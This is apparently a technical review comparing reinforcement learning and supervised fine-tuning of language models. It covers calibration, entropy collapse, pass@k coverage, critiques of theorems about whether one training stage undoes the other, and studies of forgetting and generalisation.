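Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs, so the model often lacked information. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups.

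| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass/fail reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Pass/fail reward, with a second model to predict correctness | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The pass/fail model's calibration error on HotpotQA equals its error rate, 37%, as it would if the model's confidence were near 100% on every answer. The calibration error fell during training because accuracy rose. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed and calibration got worse.

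The untrained model's high calibration error is consistent with the GPT-4 plots because the two use different measures of confidence. The plots use the probabilities that the network assigns to the options, whereas Damani and colleagues had the model write its confidence as a number. A model's probabilities can be well calibrated even when the confidence it writes is not.

Most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward. Prompting the pass/fail model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without that analysis reached 0.09. RLCR's error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large, and its model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

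### Entropy collapse

Always choosing the most likely winner also removes variety. As the probability of answering A rises from 70% to 100%, the entropy of the model's answers falls from 0.61 to zero. Researchers call a large fall in entropy during training "entropy collapse". It can reinforce itself in RL, because alternatives that the policy rarely samples are rarely rewarded. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Cui and colleagues that attributes RL's gains to this fall in entropy, which would limit how much a model can improve.

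SFT can cause the same collapse. When Zhu and colleagues trained two models on long mathematics solutions for about ten passes, their entropy dropped markedly after each pass. With only one expert response per prompt, the training loss is lowest when the model assigns all the probability to that response.

Entropy reflects differences in wording as well as method. To measure variety in method alone, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, had a language model group solutions by their main idea, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification. They sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions from Qwen3-14B-Base, before and after RL on mathematics. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

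But 12.7% of the responses after RL used a method that was absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming problem, the base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 responses, while 11 of the 16 responses after RL used binary search. The base model may still use binary search on that problem occasionally, since a method with a 5% chance of appearing in any one response is absent from 16 responses 44% of the time.

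### How pass@1 can rise while pass@100 falls

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each response to a problem succeeds with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers usually draw a larger number of responses, n, count the c correct ones, and compute the share of possible groups of k that include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Averaged over a benchmark, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k at large k measures coverage, the share of problems the model can solve at least once in k attempts.

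Now let A and B be methods instead of answers. Method A solves 70% of the problems in a set, method B solves the other 30%, and the model can't predict which method a problem needs. Before RL, it uses A 70% of the time. RL raises this to 99.9%.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved before RL | Problems solved after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 70% |
| 10 | 99% | 70% |
| 100 | 100% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89% |

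RL improved the model for a user who samples one response but made it much worse for a user who can sample a hundred and check them. The model still uses method B, but only once in a thousand responses.

Coverage can also rise without the model learning a new way to solve a problem. If RL increases the success rate on a hard problem from 0.01% to 1%, pass@100 goes from 1% to 63%.

### Does RLVR add abilities?

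*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using up to k = 1,024 responses per problem. The RL models scored higher at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL version at k = 128.

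They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty, and followed both measures:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

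Accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, but coverage of them shrank. In a separate comparison on AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its RL version solved 19, all among those 23. In a test on only two problems, the base model also gave high probability to the RL model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent and is limited by the base model's abilities.

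Low entropy explains only part of the loss of coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. In contrast, a model trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k. Expert responses can contain methods that a model would almost never sample.

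### Lucky answers

Pass@k usually checks only the final answer, so more attempts give a model more chances to guess correctly. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a program that picked one at random each time would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a multiple-choice question with four options, that chance reaches 99% in 16 attempts.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a success only if the reasoning was also correct. They had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each solution several times, and compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RL on mathematics. When only final answers counted, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the RL model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME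 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers were too different from the training data.

They also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning on the training problems if correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. The theorem explains why correct reasoning becomes more frequent but doesn't show that the reasoning is new, so it is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view.

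Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the solutions to problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They found the same loss of coverage in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass every test.

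The choice of metric thus explains much of the disagreement about AIME, but not the results in programming. The evidence for AIME 2024 is still weak because the manual check covered very few problems and the larger study relies on a judge that can make mistakes.

### Coverage depends on the task

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported gains and losses of coverage from the same training runs. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another copy of Qwen with 5,000 programming problems added. They then drew 1,024 responses per test problem. The table shows scores before and after RL:

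| Model and training | Test | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, mathematics | AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| Gemma, mathematics | AIME 2025 | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| Qwen, mathematics | CodeContests | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| Qwen, mathematics and code | CodeContests | 19.7% → 31.6% | 63.1% → 60.5% |
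| Qwen, mathematics | BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
| Gemma, mathematics | BoxNet | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

The largest gains in coverage came on BoxNet, a puzzle task that both models rarely solved before RL. Raising a tiny chance of success on such a task can let a model solve many more problems. When a model already covers most problems, RL has less room to increase coverage and more room to reduce it.

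The AIME changes are too small to support a conclusion. Qwen's decline on AIME 2024 comes from two problems, one of which the base model solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. Its gain on AIME 2025 also comes from two problems, one of which the RL model solved only once. A score of zero also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since 1,024 failures in 1,024 attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.29%.

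Some changes on CodeContests are much too large to be due to chance. One problem is to add up the differences between all pairs in a long list. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, sometimes with a fast program that sorted the list first. After RL on mathematics and code, every program the model wrote ran out of time. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the number of correct attempts rose from 0 to 74. Out of 377 problems, the RL-trained model failed 22 that the base model had solved and solved 12 that the base model had not.

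Cheng and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why coverage can rise or fall. In the model, RL only changes how often a policy picks each method from a fixed list. Coverage at N attempts depends mainly on problems with a success rate near 1/N, and training can raise or lower those rates. Coverage can therefore rise without new methods, but this doesn't show that RL never creates any, because the model assumes the list is fixed.

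### Longer and compositional training

The results on longer training conflict. Coverage fell steadily over the 450 training steps in Yue and colleagues' study, but Hu and colleagues describe a project called ProRL in which prolonged RL produced solutions absent from the base model. Training length may not be the only reason for the difference, since ProRL's developers suggested that earlier experiments had both stopped too soon and been limited to a single field, such as mathematics.

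Testing whether a model can combine skills is a cleaner test of new ability, because researchers can first check that it has each skill. In synthetic tasks that Hu and colleagues survey, RL taught models to combine skills in unfamiliar ways if SFT had first taught the skills individually, but RL generalised poorly if SFT had used complete solutions instead.

The results of RL also depend on the training problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by RL on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) included two-part problems in the training set and tested models on three-part ones. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RL, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%.

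Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found similar generalisation without SFT. Their task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After RL, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and built expressions with unfamiliar structures, though they still struggled with some deeply nested ones.

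Even RL on composed problems may not teach a model to combine its skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each part needs the previous result. RL on chains of three to five parts greatly improved performance if the SFT data had included two-part chains. Without them, RL didn't help, even though the model had the individual skills. One likely reason is that a model that never completes a chain never earns a reward. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this result is in tension with work by Yuan and colleagues, in which RL taught models to combine skills they already had.

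## Does the second stage of training undo the first?

In the experiments on chained algebra problems, RL depended on what SFT had taught earlier. But a later stage of training can also remove what an earlier one taught, and Niu and colleagues at Huawei try to prove that it must. They split every alternating recipe into two cases, RL after SFT and SFT after RL, and argue that RL raises the SFT loss in the first case and SFT lowers the reward in the second.

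### RL after SFT

Theorem 3.1 assumes that SFT has succeeded completely, so the model gives every response the same probability as the experts do. RL then starts from this model, uses it as the reference model in the KL penalty, and runs until it reaches the optimal policy. Niu and colleagues prove that the SFT loss rises by

C₁ = log Z − E[r]/β

averaged over prompts. E[r] is the average reward of the expert responses, Z is the constant from the formula for the optimal policy, and C₁ is never negative.

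The proof starts from that formula, π_RL(y) = π_SFT(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms gives

−log π_RL(y) = −log π_SFT(y) + log Z − r(y)/β

When we average over the expert responses, the left side becomes the SFT loss after RL, the first term on the right becomes the loss before RL, and the remaining terms become C₁. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the SFT model's responses, which have the same distribution as the experts'. The exponential function curves upward, so its average is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality). Log Z is therefore at least E[r]/β, which means C₁ can't be negative.

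C₁ is also a KL divergence. Rearranging the formula shows that log Z − r(y)/β equals log(π_SFT(y)/π_RL(y)), and averaging this over the SFT model's responses gives KL(π_SFT ‖ π_RL).

In the three-solution example with β = 0.2, log Z is 4.78 for the verifier and 4.04 for the preference reward. The table gives the change in −log π for each expert response:

| Expert response | Share of experts | Change after RL with verifier | Change after RL with preference reward |
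|---|---|---|---|
| A (short, correct) | 50% | −0.22 | +3.04 |
| B (long, correct) | 30% | −0.22 | −0.96 |
| C (wrong) | 20% | +4.78 | +0.04 |
| Average, C₁ | | +0.78 | +1.24 |

The SFT loss rises on average in both cases because it goes up when a model departs from its experts, whether or not they were right. With the verifier, both correct solutions became more probable, and the entire rise comes from C, the mistake that the model stopped copying. With the preference reward, nearly all of the rise comes from A, a correct solution that half the experts wrote and that the model became less likely to produce.

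The size of the rise depends heavily on β. With the verifier and β = 0.1, C₁ is 1.78 instead of 0.78, but accuracy improves by less than 0.2 points. As β approaches zero, C₁ grows without limit, because the model gives less and less probability to a response that experts write a fifth of the time.

### When the SFT loss has to rise

Theorem 3.1 depends more on its starting point than on RL. It starts from a model that matches the experts exactly, which has the lowest possible SFT loss. Any change to that model's distribution raises the loss, whether it comes from RL, training on unrelated text or random noise in the weights. The theorem's main contribution is the size of the rise at the RL optimum.

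For the same reason, merging the two stages would not avoid the rise. Niu and colleagues recommend treating SFT and RL as one joint optimisation problem. But if the experts are right 80% of the time, any model that is right more often has a higher SFT loss, however developers trained it:

| Accuracy after training | Smallest possible rise in SFT loss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.04 |
| 95% | 0.14 |
| 99% | 0.43 |
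| 99.9% | 0.88 |

Each value is the KL divergence from an 80/20 split between right and wrong answers to the new split. A model reaches this value by keeping the correct solutions in their original proportions relative to one another.

The conflict disappears when all the expert responses to a prompt earn the same reward, because Jensen's inequality then becomes an equality and C₁ is zero. If the experts wrote only A and B, every response would earn a reward of 1. A model that matched them would already be right every time, and RL would have nothing to change. Correct demonstrations therefore need not conflict with a correctness verifier. A few mistakes in the demonstrations add little conflict. If the verifier rejects 1% of the expert responses, C₁ is only 0.04 at β = 0.2.

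Real SFT stops short of a perfect match, so RL can then lower the SFT loss. Niu and colleagues overlook this when they claim, before stating the theorem, that once SFT has reached a low loss, any RL that improves the reward must raise it. Suppose the experts write only A and B, in a ratio of five to three, but the SFT model writes A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Its SFT loss is 0.88. Optimal RL with a verifier that passes only A and B multiplies their probabilities by about 1.25 and nearly eliminates C. Accuracy rises from 80% to 99.8%, and the loss falls to 0.66, almost exactly its minimum. Under the formula for the optimal policy, both objectives improve whenever a model sometimes fails a prompt on which every expert response passes.

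In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) analyse an idealised case of this kind, which they call expert conditioning. The experts' distribution is a filtered model like the one described earlier, so SFT and RL share a target as β approaches zero. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) also finds SFT and RL compatible, in a simplified model where the reward is the total probability of all correct answers. Used separately, each method can reach high accuracy on the kinds of problem that the training data covers, but the result doesn't address using one after the other.

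A rise in SFT loss doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost ability. InstructGPT's human ratings, for example, kept improving after its SFT loss had begun to rise. Conversely, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that as SFT continued, the loss kept falling on both training and test data while accuracy declined on problems that differed from the training set. Malladi and colleagues found that a model with a higher cross-entropy loss can solve more problems when it has several attempts at each.

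C₁ is a KL divergence, and a model with a larger KL divergence has not necessarily forgotten more. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), an RL model retained more of an earlier task than an SFT model did, even though the RL model had the larger KL divergence in its outputs.

### SFT after RL

For the opposite order, Niu and colleagues begin with a bound on small updates, Proposition 1. Here π_RL is the model before SFT and π_SFT the model after it. Let B be an upper limit on KL(π_SFT ‖ π_RL), averaged over prompts, and suppose that every reward lies between −R and R. Then

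reward after SFT ≤ reward before SFT + R√(2B)

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probability of any set of responses can differ between two distributions when the KL divergence between them is small. With rewards of +1 and −1 and B = 0.02, SFT can raise or lower the average reward by at most 0.2, or 10 points of accuracy. Because the limit applies in both directions, the proposition provides no evidence that SFT does harm.

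Theorem 4.1 is meant to provide it. It assumes that SFT moves the policy by a KL divergence of at least a, which is positive, and at most A, which is finite. The conclusion is that the average reward falls by at least C₂ = λa for some positive constant λ. The proof depends on a single inequality, the KL-growth condition:

J(π) ≤ J(π_RL) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_RL)

This condition must hold for every policy π within the allowed distance, and J is now the average reward without the KL penalty. The theorem follows directly from setting π to the model after SFT. Niu and colleagues describe the RL model as a maximum with enough curvature that any move away from it lowers the reward. But their formal assumption covers only the size of the SFT update, and they assert the growth condition in the proof without deriving it.

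The condition fails on any prompt with two correct answers. Suppose that after RL, a model writes correct answer A 62.5% of the time and correct answer B 37.5% of the time, and SFT on new demonstrations then makes them equally common. The KL divergence is 0.03, which satisfies the theorem's assumption, but every response is still correct, so the average reward is still 1.

More generally, if a policy already earns the highest possible reward on every prompt, no update that meets the assumption can lower its reward. Such a policy produces only top-scoring responses. KL(π_SFT ‖ π_RL) is finite only if every response the model can produce after SFT is one the RL model could already produce, so those responses must all be top-scoring too.

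RL usually doesn't reach that policy, for example because of the KL penalty, in which case SFT can increase the reward. In the preference example, the RL optimum wrote B 78% of the time and averaged a score of 0.94. SFT on demonstrations of B alone would raise the average to 1. The growth condition might still hold around a local maximum of a particular network, but someone would have to show that it does.

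A version of the theorem is true if J includes the KL penalty. The derivation of the optimal policy π\* gave J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*), so the growth condition holds exactly with λ = β. If RL has reached its optimum, SFT that raises KL(π ‖ π\*) to at least a lowers the penalised objective by at least βa. However, the entire decline can come from the penalty. When SFT makes the model always write B, the penalised objective falls by 0.05 while the reward rises by 0.06.

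When SFT runs to completion, the model matches the demonstrations, so its average reward equals theirs, whatever RL had achieved. In the three-solution example, SFT on the original experts' demonstrations would erase the gains from either reward. SFT on demonstrations that score higher than the RL model's own responses would instead increase its average reward.

SFT after RL could discard a working strategy without lowering the reward on the training problems. This possibility follows from the idealised setting that Cheng and colleagues analyse, in which RL strengthens every strategy that works on those problems, while SFT keeps only those that the demonstrations support. The loss would matter only on new problems where the remaining strategies fail.

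### The grammar experiment

Niu and colleagues tested both orders of SFT and RL on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model had to judge whether sentences from CoLA, a collection of 10,657 English sentences from linguistics publications, were grammatically acceptable. RL used GRPO with a reward of +1 for the correct label and −1 otherwise. SFT made two passes over a training set that gave the correct label as the expert response.

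When Niu and colleagues ran RL after SFT, the loss on the SFT test set jumped as soon as RL began and eventually exceeded that of the untrained model. In their plot, the loss stays at roughly 0.20 or below, which means the model still gave the expert's tokens a typical probability of about 80% or more. They report no accuracy for this training order, so the rise in loss doesn't show whether the model became worse at judging sentences.

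When SFT followed RL, the average reward dropped sharply and finished at 0.343 (about 67% accuracy), below the untrained model's 0.385 (about 69%). The scoring was lenient about format and used the last occurrence of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" in each response.

Both results are in the direction the theorems predict, but the theorems don't explain them. Each sentence has one correct label, which the expert response gives, so every expert response should earn +1. C₁ is then zero for a model that matches the experts, and running SFT to completion would bring the reward to 1. Something the theorems leave out must have contributed to both declines.

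Overconfidence after RL could explain the higher SFT loss. Suppose a model is right about 90% of unseen sentences. Its loss is 0.33 if it is 90% confident in every answer and 0.69 if it is 99.9% confident, even though its accuracy is the same.

Format is another possible cause. The RL reward required a strict format, and Niu and colleagues note that the SFT model could write labels in slightly different ways. If the checker rejected some of these variants, RL would have trained the model to stop using them. The SFT loss would then rise even if the model's judgements stayed the same.

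The final reward is also hard to interpret. Linguists marked about 70% of CoLA's sentences as acceptable, so a program that always answered "acceptable" would earn about 0.4, more than either the untrained model or the final one. The untrained and final models differ by about 2 points in accuracy, which could easily happen by chance on a test set of about a thousand sentences. The sharp drop when SFT began is better evidence that SFT replaced what RL had taught. Finding out whether the earlier RL affected the final result would require the reward of a model trained only with SFT. If that model also scored about 0.34, the SFT run itself would be responsible for the low reward.

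An experiment with one small model and one two-way classification task can show that a second stage of training sometimes undoes the first, but not how much this matters for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens and can solve most problems in several ways.

### Interference in other settings

An earlier impossibility result concerns DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) analyze a simple mathematical model in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features of each prompt and response. They prove that for some datasets, DPO followed by SFT leaves a weighted sum of the two losses a constant distance above its minimum, however long each stage lasts. If training instead picks one of the two losses at random at every step, the gap shrinks toward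 zero in proportion to log T/√T, where T is the number of steps.

This result is more relevant to whether to train in stages, because it compares the final model with the best available compromise, whereas the theorems of Niu and colleagues compare it with a model already at the optimum of one objective. In a toy example from Fernando and colleagues, some settings of the weights were good for both losses, but sequential training failed to reach them. The objectives were compatible, and the damage came from training on only one of them at each stage.

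However, the theorem guarantees only that such datasets exist, not that typical ones behave this way. Fernando and colleagues therefore trained Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, with DPO on human preferences and then with SFT on responses written by GPT-4. The resulting models were biased toward the SFT objective, even when the DPO stage was five times as long.

SFT may overwrite RL more readily than RL overwrites SFT because SFT changes the network's weights more. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, trained models with each method, using the same learning rate and amount of data. SFT changed the weights much more in every layer. They then reversed a random half of the changes from each method. The RL model's average score on six reasoning tests fell from 35.5 to 29.9, while the SFT model's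 fell only from 29.3 to 28.4. Reversing a tenth of the SFT changes raised the SFT model's score slightly, to 29.6.

RL's changes thus appear small but mostly necessary, while many of SFT's appear redundant. Yuan and colleagues hypothesise that the larger SFT updates overwrite the RL ones, and that the effect might reverse if RL made the larger updates. Their measurements fit this explanation but don't establish it, since SFT and RL also differ in their data and objectives. In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in the models' output probabilities, which SFT shifted broadly and RL changed selectively.

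Later papers differ in how cautiously they describe the non-decoupling theorems. Malladi and colleagues write that the interference follows under the assumptions of Niu and colleagues. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *DeReason* that the second stage necessarily degrades the first. Yet their own 4-billion-parameter model averaged 43.8 on four reasoning benchmarks after SFT on easier problems and RL on harder ones, compared with 41.8 after SFT alone and 37.6 after RL alone. These scores are consistent with Theorem 3.1, which concerns the SFT loss rather than accuracy. Gains from SFT can also carry over into RL. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026), fixing two bugs in the SFT software raised both the reward at the start of RL and the final score.

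## Which method forgets less and generalises better?

A second stage of training can also affect skills that neither stage was meant to change. Forgetting is the loss of abilities a model had before training, and generalisation is success on problems unlike those in training. An influential claim from early 2025 is that RL generalises while SFT memorises.

### Two tasks with changed rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a text-and-image model, on two tasks whose rules they could change. In one, a card game, the model must combine four cards into an expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt includes the new values. With a jack, a 6 and two 4s, the model could answer 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 in training but would need an expression such as 4 × (11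 − 6) + 4 in the test. In the other task, the model follows walking directions through real streets. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", and the test required relative ones such as "slightly left".

Every run started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model after some initial SFT. Chu and colleagues then gave it either more SFT or RL, with equal computation. During RL the model could revise its answer after feedback from the verifier. The table shows scores under the changed rules, as the share of games won or of navigation steps taken correctly:

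| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Changing the images instead of the rules gave the same pattern. After training on black suits only, accuracy on red suits rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with SFT.

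The largest drop in the table looks more like forgetting than a failure to generalise. The starting checkpoint already handled relative directions well, and more SFT removed that ability. In the card task, every training prompt stated the same rule, so a model that ignored it and always counted a jack as 10 would have fitted the SFT demonstrations perfectly and also earned full reward under RL. The reward alone therefore can't explain why RL preserved the ability to follow a new rule.

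RL's gains in the card game were small and depended on letting the model revise its answers. Performance rose 6.0 points when the model could make up to ten attempts with feedback, and 0.5 points when it had one attempt. RL also failed to restore performance under the changed rule when it started from a checkpoint that SFT had badly overfitted.

### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under both SFT and RL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. SFT and RL used the same prompts, and RL had a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT demonstrations were correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered skills such as general knowledge and programming.

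Conservative training settings reduce forgetting but also limit learning, so the comparison used the best trade-offs among dozens of models trained with different settings. As accuracy on the new task rose, RL models kept nearly all of their earlier scores, while SFT models' earlier scores fell, most sharply in mathematics. SFT on the chemistry task produced the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

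The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. To test this more thoroughly, Shenfeld and colleagues used a toy task. They trained a small network to classify images of clothing and handwritten digits, then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone. During fine-tuning, they accepted any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8.

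The KL divergence predicted how much of the clothing task the network forgot, and a single curve fit the results from every method with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). Measures of how much the network's weights had changed predicted forgetting less well, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the KL curve had an R² of 0.71.

The toy task also let them separate the SFT loss from its data. Suppose the starting network, shown a 4, gives each even label a probability of 16% and each odd label 4%. One of their SFT datasets labelled every even digit 0. A network that learned this perfectly would have a KL(π ‖ π₀) of 1.83. The ideal dataset would spread its labels equally over the five even digits, for a KL of only 0.22. Both networks would always be correct. (The trained network comes first here to keep the values finite. KL in this order predicted forgetting almost as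 well, with an R² of 0.93.)

SFT on the ideal labels forgot less than RL did, so cross-entropy loss doesn't cause forgetting by itself, at least in this task. The forgetting came from training on labels that moved the network far from its starting point when equally correct labels would have moved it less.

RL tends to find the closer solutions because it samples responses the model already gives and strengthens those that pass. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL converges to the nearest fully correct policy, but the proof assumes a family of policies that neural networks don't generally belong to. In the three-solution example, RL without a KL penalty didn't reach the nearest policy, but its KL from the start was only 0.24, compared with 1.20 for a model trained on demonstrations that all use B.

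### Why mode-seeking can protect old skills

Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, multiple-choice knowledge questions or Countdown, and measured the average drop on the other tasks, along with mathematics and two safety tests. The SFT demonstrations were correct responses from Llama 3.3 70B. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement:

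| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | RL gain | RL drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

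Some of the loss under SFT may come from a change in answer format. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate on a conversation benchmark fell from 41.6% to zero, which suggests that it had stopped answering conversationally. But Shenfeld and colleagues also found that SFT changed models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs more than RL did. On a scale where 1 means no change from the starting model, RL models scored 0.94 and SFT models 0.56.

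These results are surprising because one might expect mode-covering SFT (forward KL) to preserve more of the old behaviour than mode-seeking RL (reverse KL). Chen and colleagues examined this in a simulation with bell curves, where the target distribution had one hump for old skills and one for the new task.

They first gave the policy a single hump over the old skills, and this hump had to stretch or move to reach the new task. When its overlap with the new hump had grown by 0.9 (full overlap is 1), its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under the forward KL and 0.70 under the reverse KL. The forward KL caused less forgetting in this case, as is usually expected.

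Chen and colleagues then gave the policy two humps, one over the old skills and a spare one between those skills and the new task. Training with the reverse KL moved the spare hump to the new task and barely changed the old one. Training with the forward KL, which used samples only from the new task, moved probability out of the old hump, which lost 0.12 of its overlap. They argue that a real language model is more like this two-humped policy because it already has many distinct behaviours. When they moved the new task further from the spare hump, the reverse KL began to cause forgetting too. RL's protection against forgetting therefore seems to depend on the model already doing something close to what the new task requires.

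### On-policy data or negative examples?

RL differs from SFT in several ways, any of which could explain the gap. Lai and colleagues also found in 2025 that RL forgets less, but their explanation does not rely on on-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues describe this explanation as learning from negative examples, while Chen and colleagues describe it as a side effect of how RL estimates advantages. Both Shenfeld's and Chen's groups found experimental evidence against it.

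Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| Source of responses | Correct responses only | Correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | RL with reward 1 or 0 and no baseline | GRPO |
| Fixed dataset | SFT | SimPO, which trains on pairs of a correct and an incorrect response |

Models forgot little under the two methods that used the current model's responses and much more under the two that used a fixed dataset. Adding incorrect responses made little difference in either case.

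Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO and saw about the same forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. They also replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm, which they ran on the raw reward without an advantage estimate. REINFORCE still caused much less forgetting than SFT, but the models learned less than under GRPO. Llama 3.1 8B gained 7.5 points on Countdown, compared with 60.4 under GRPO.

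The responses also have to come from a fairly recent version of the model. SFT on correct responses that the starting model generated once still caused severe forgetting. When Chen and colleagues generated new responses before each pass over the data, SFT matched the accuracy of training on expert responses with little or no forgetting.

After the toy experiment, it is surprising that SFT on the model's own correct responses did not prevent forgetting. Correct samples from the starting model follow the correct distribution nearest to it, but SFT on them did not produce that distribution. For Llama 3.2 1B trained on knowledge questions, the KL from the starting model was 39.3 after this SFT and 4.1 after RL. Repeated training on a few fixed responses per prompt may have taught the model their exact wording. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but also the gain on the new task.

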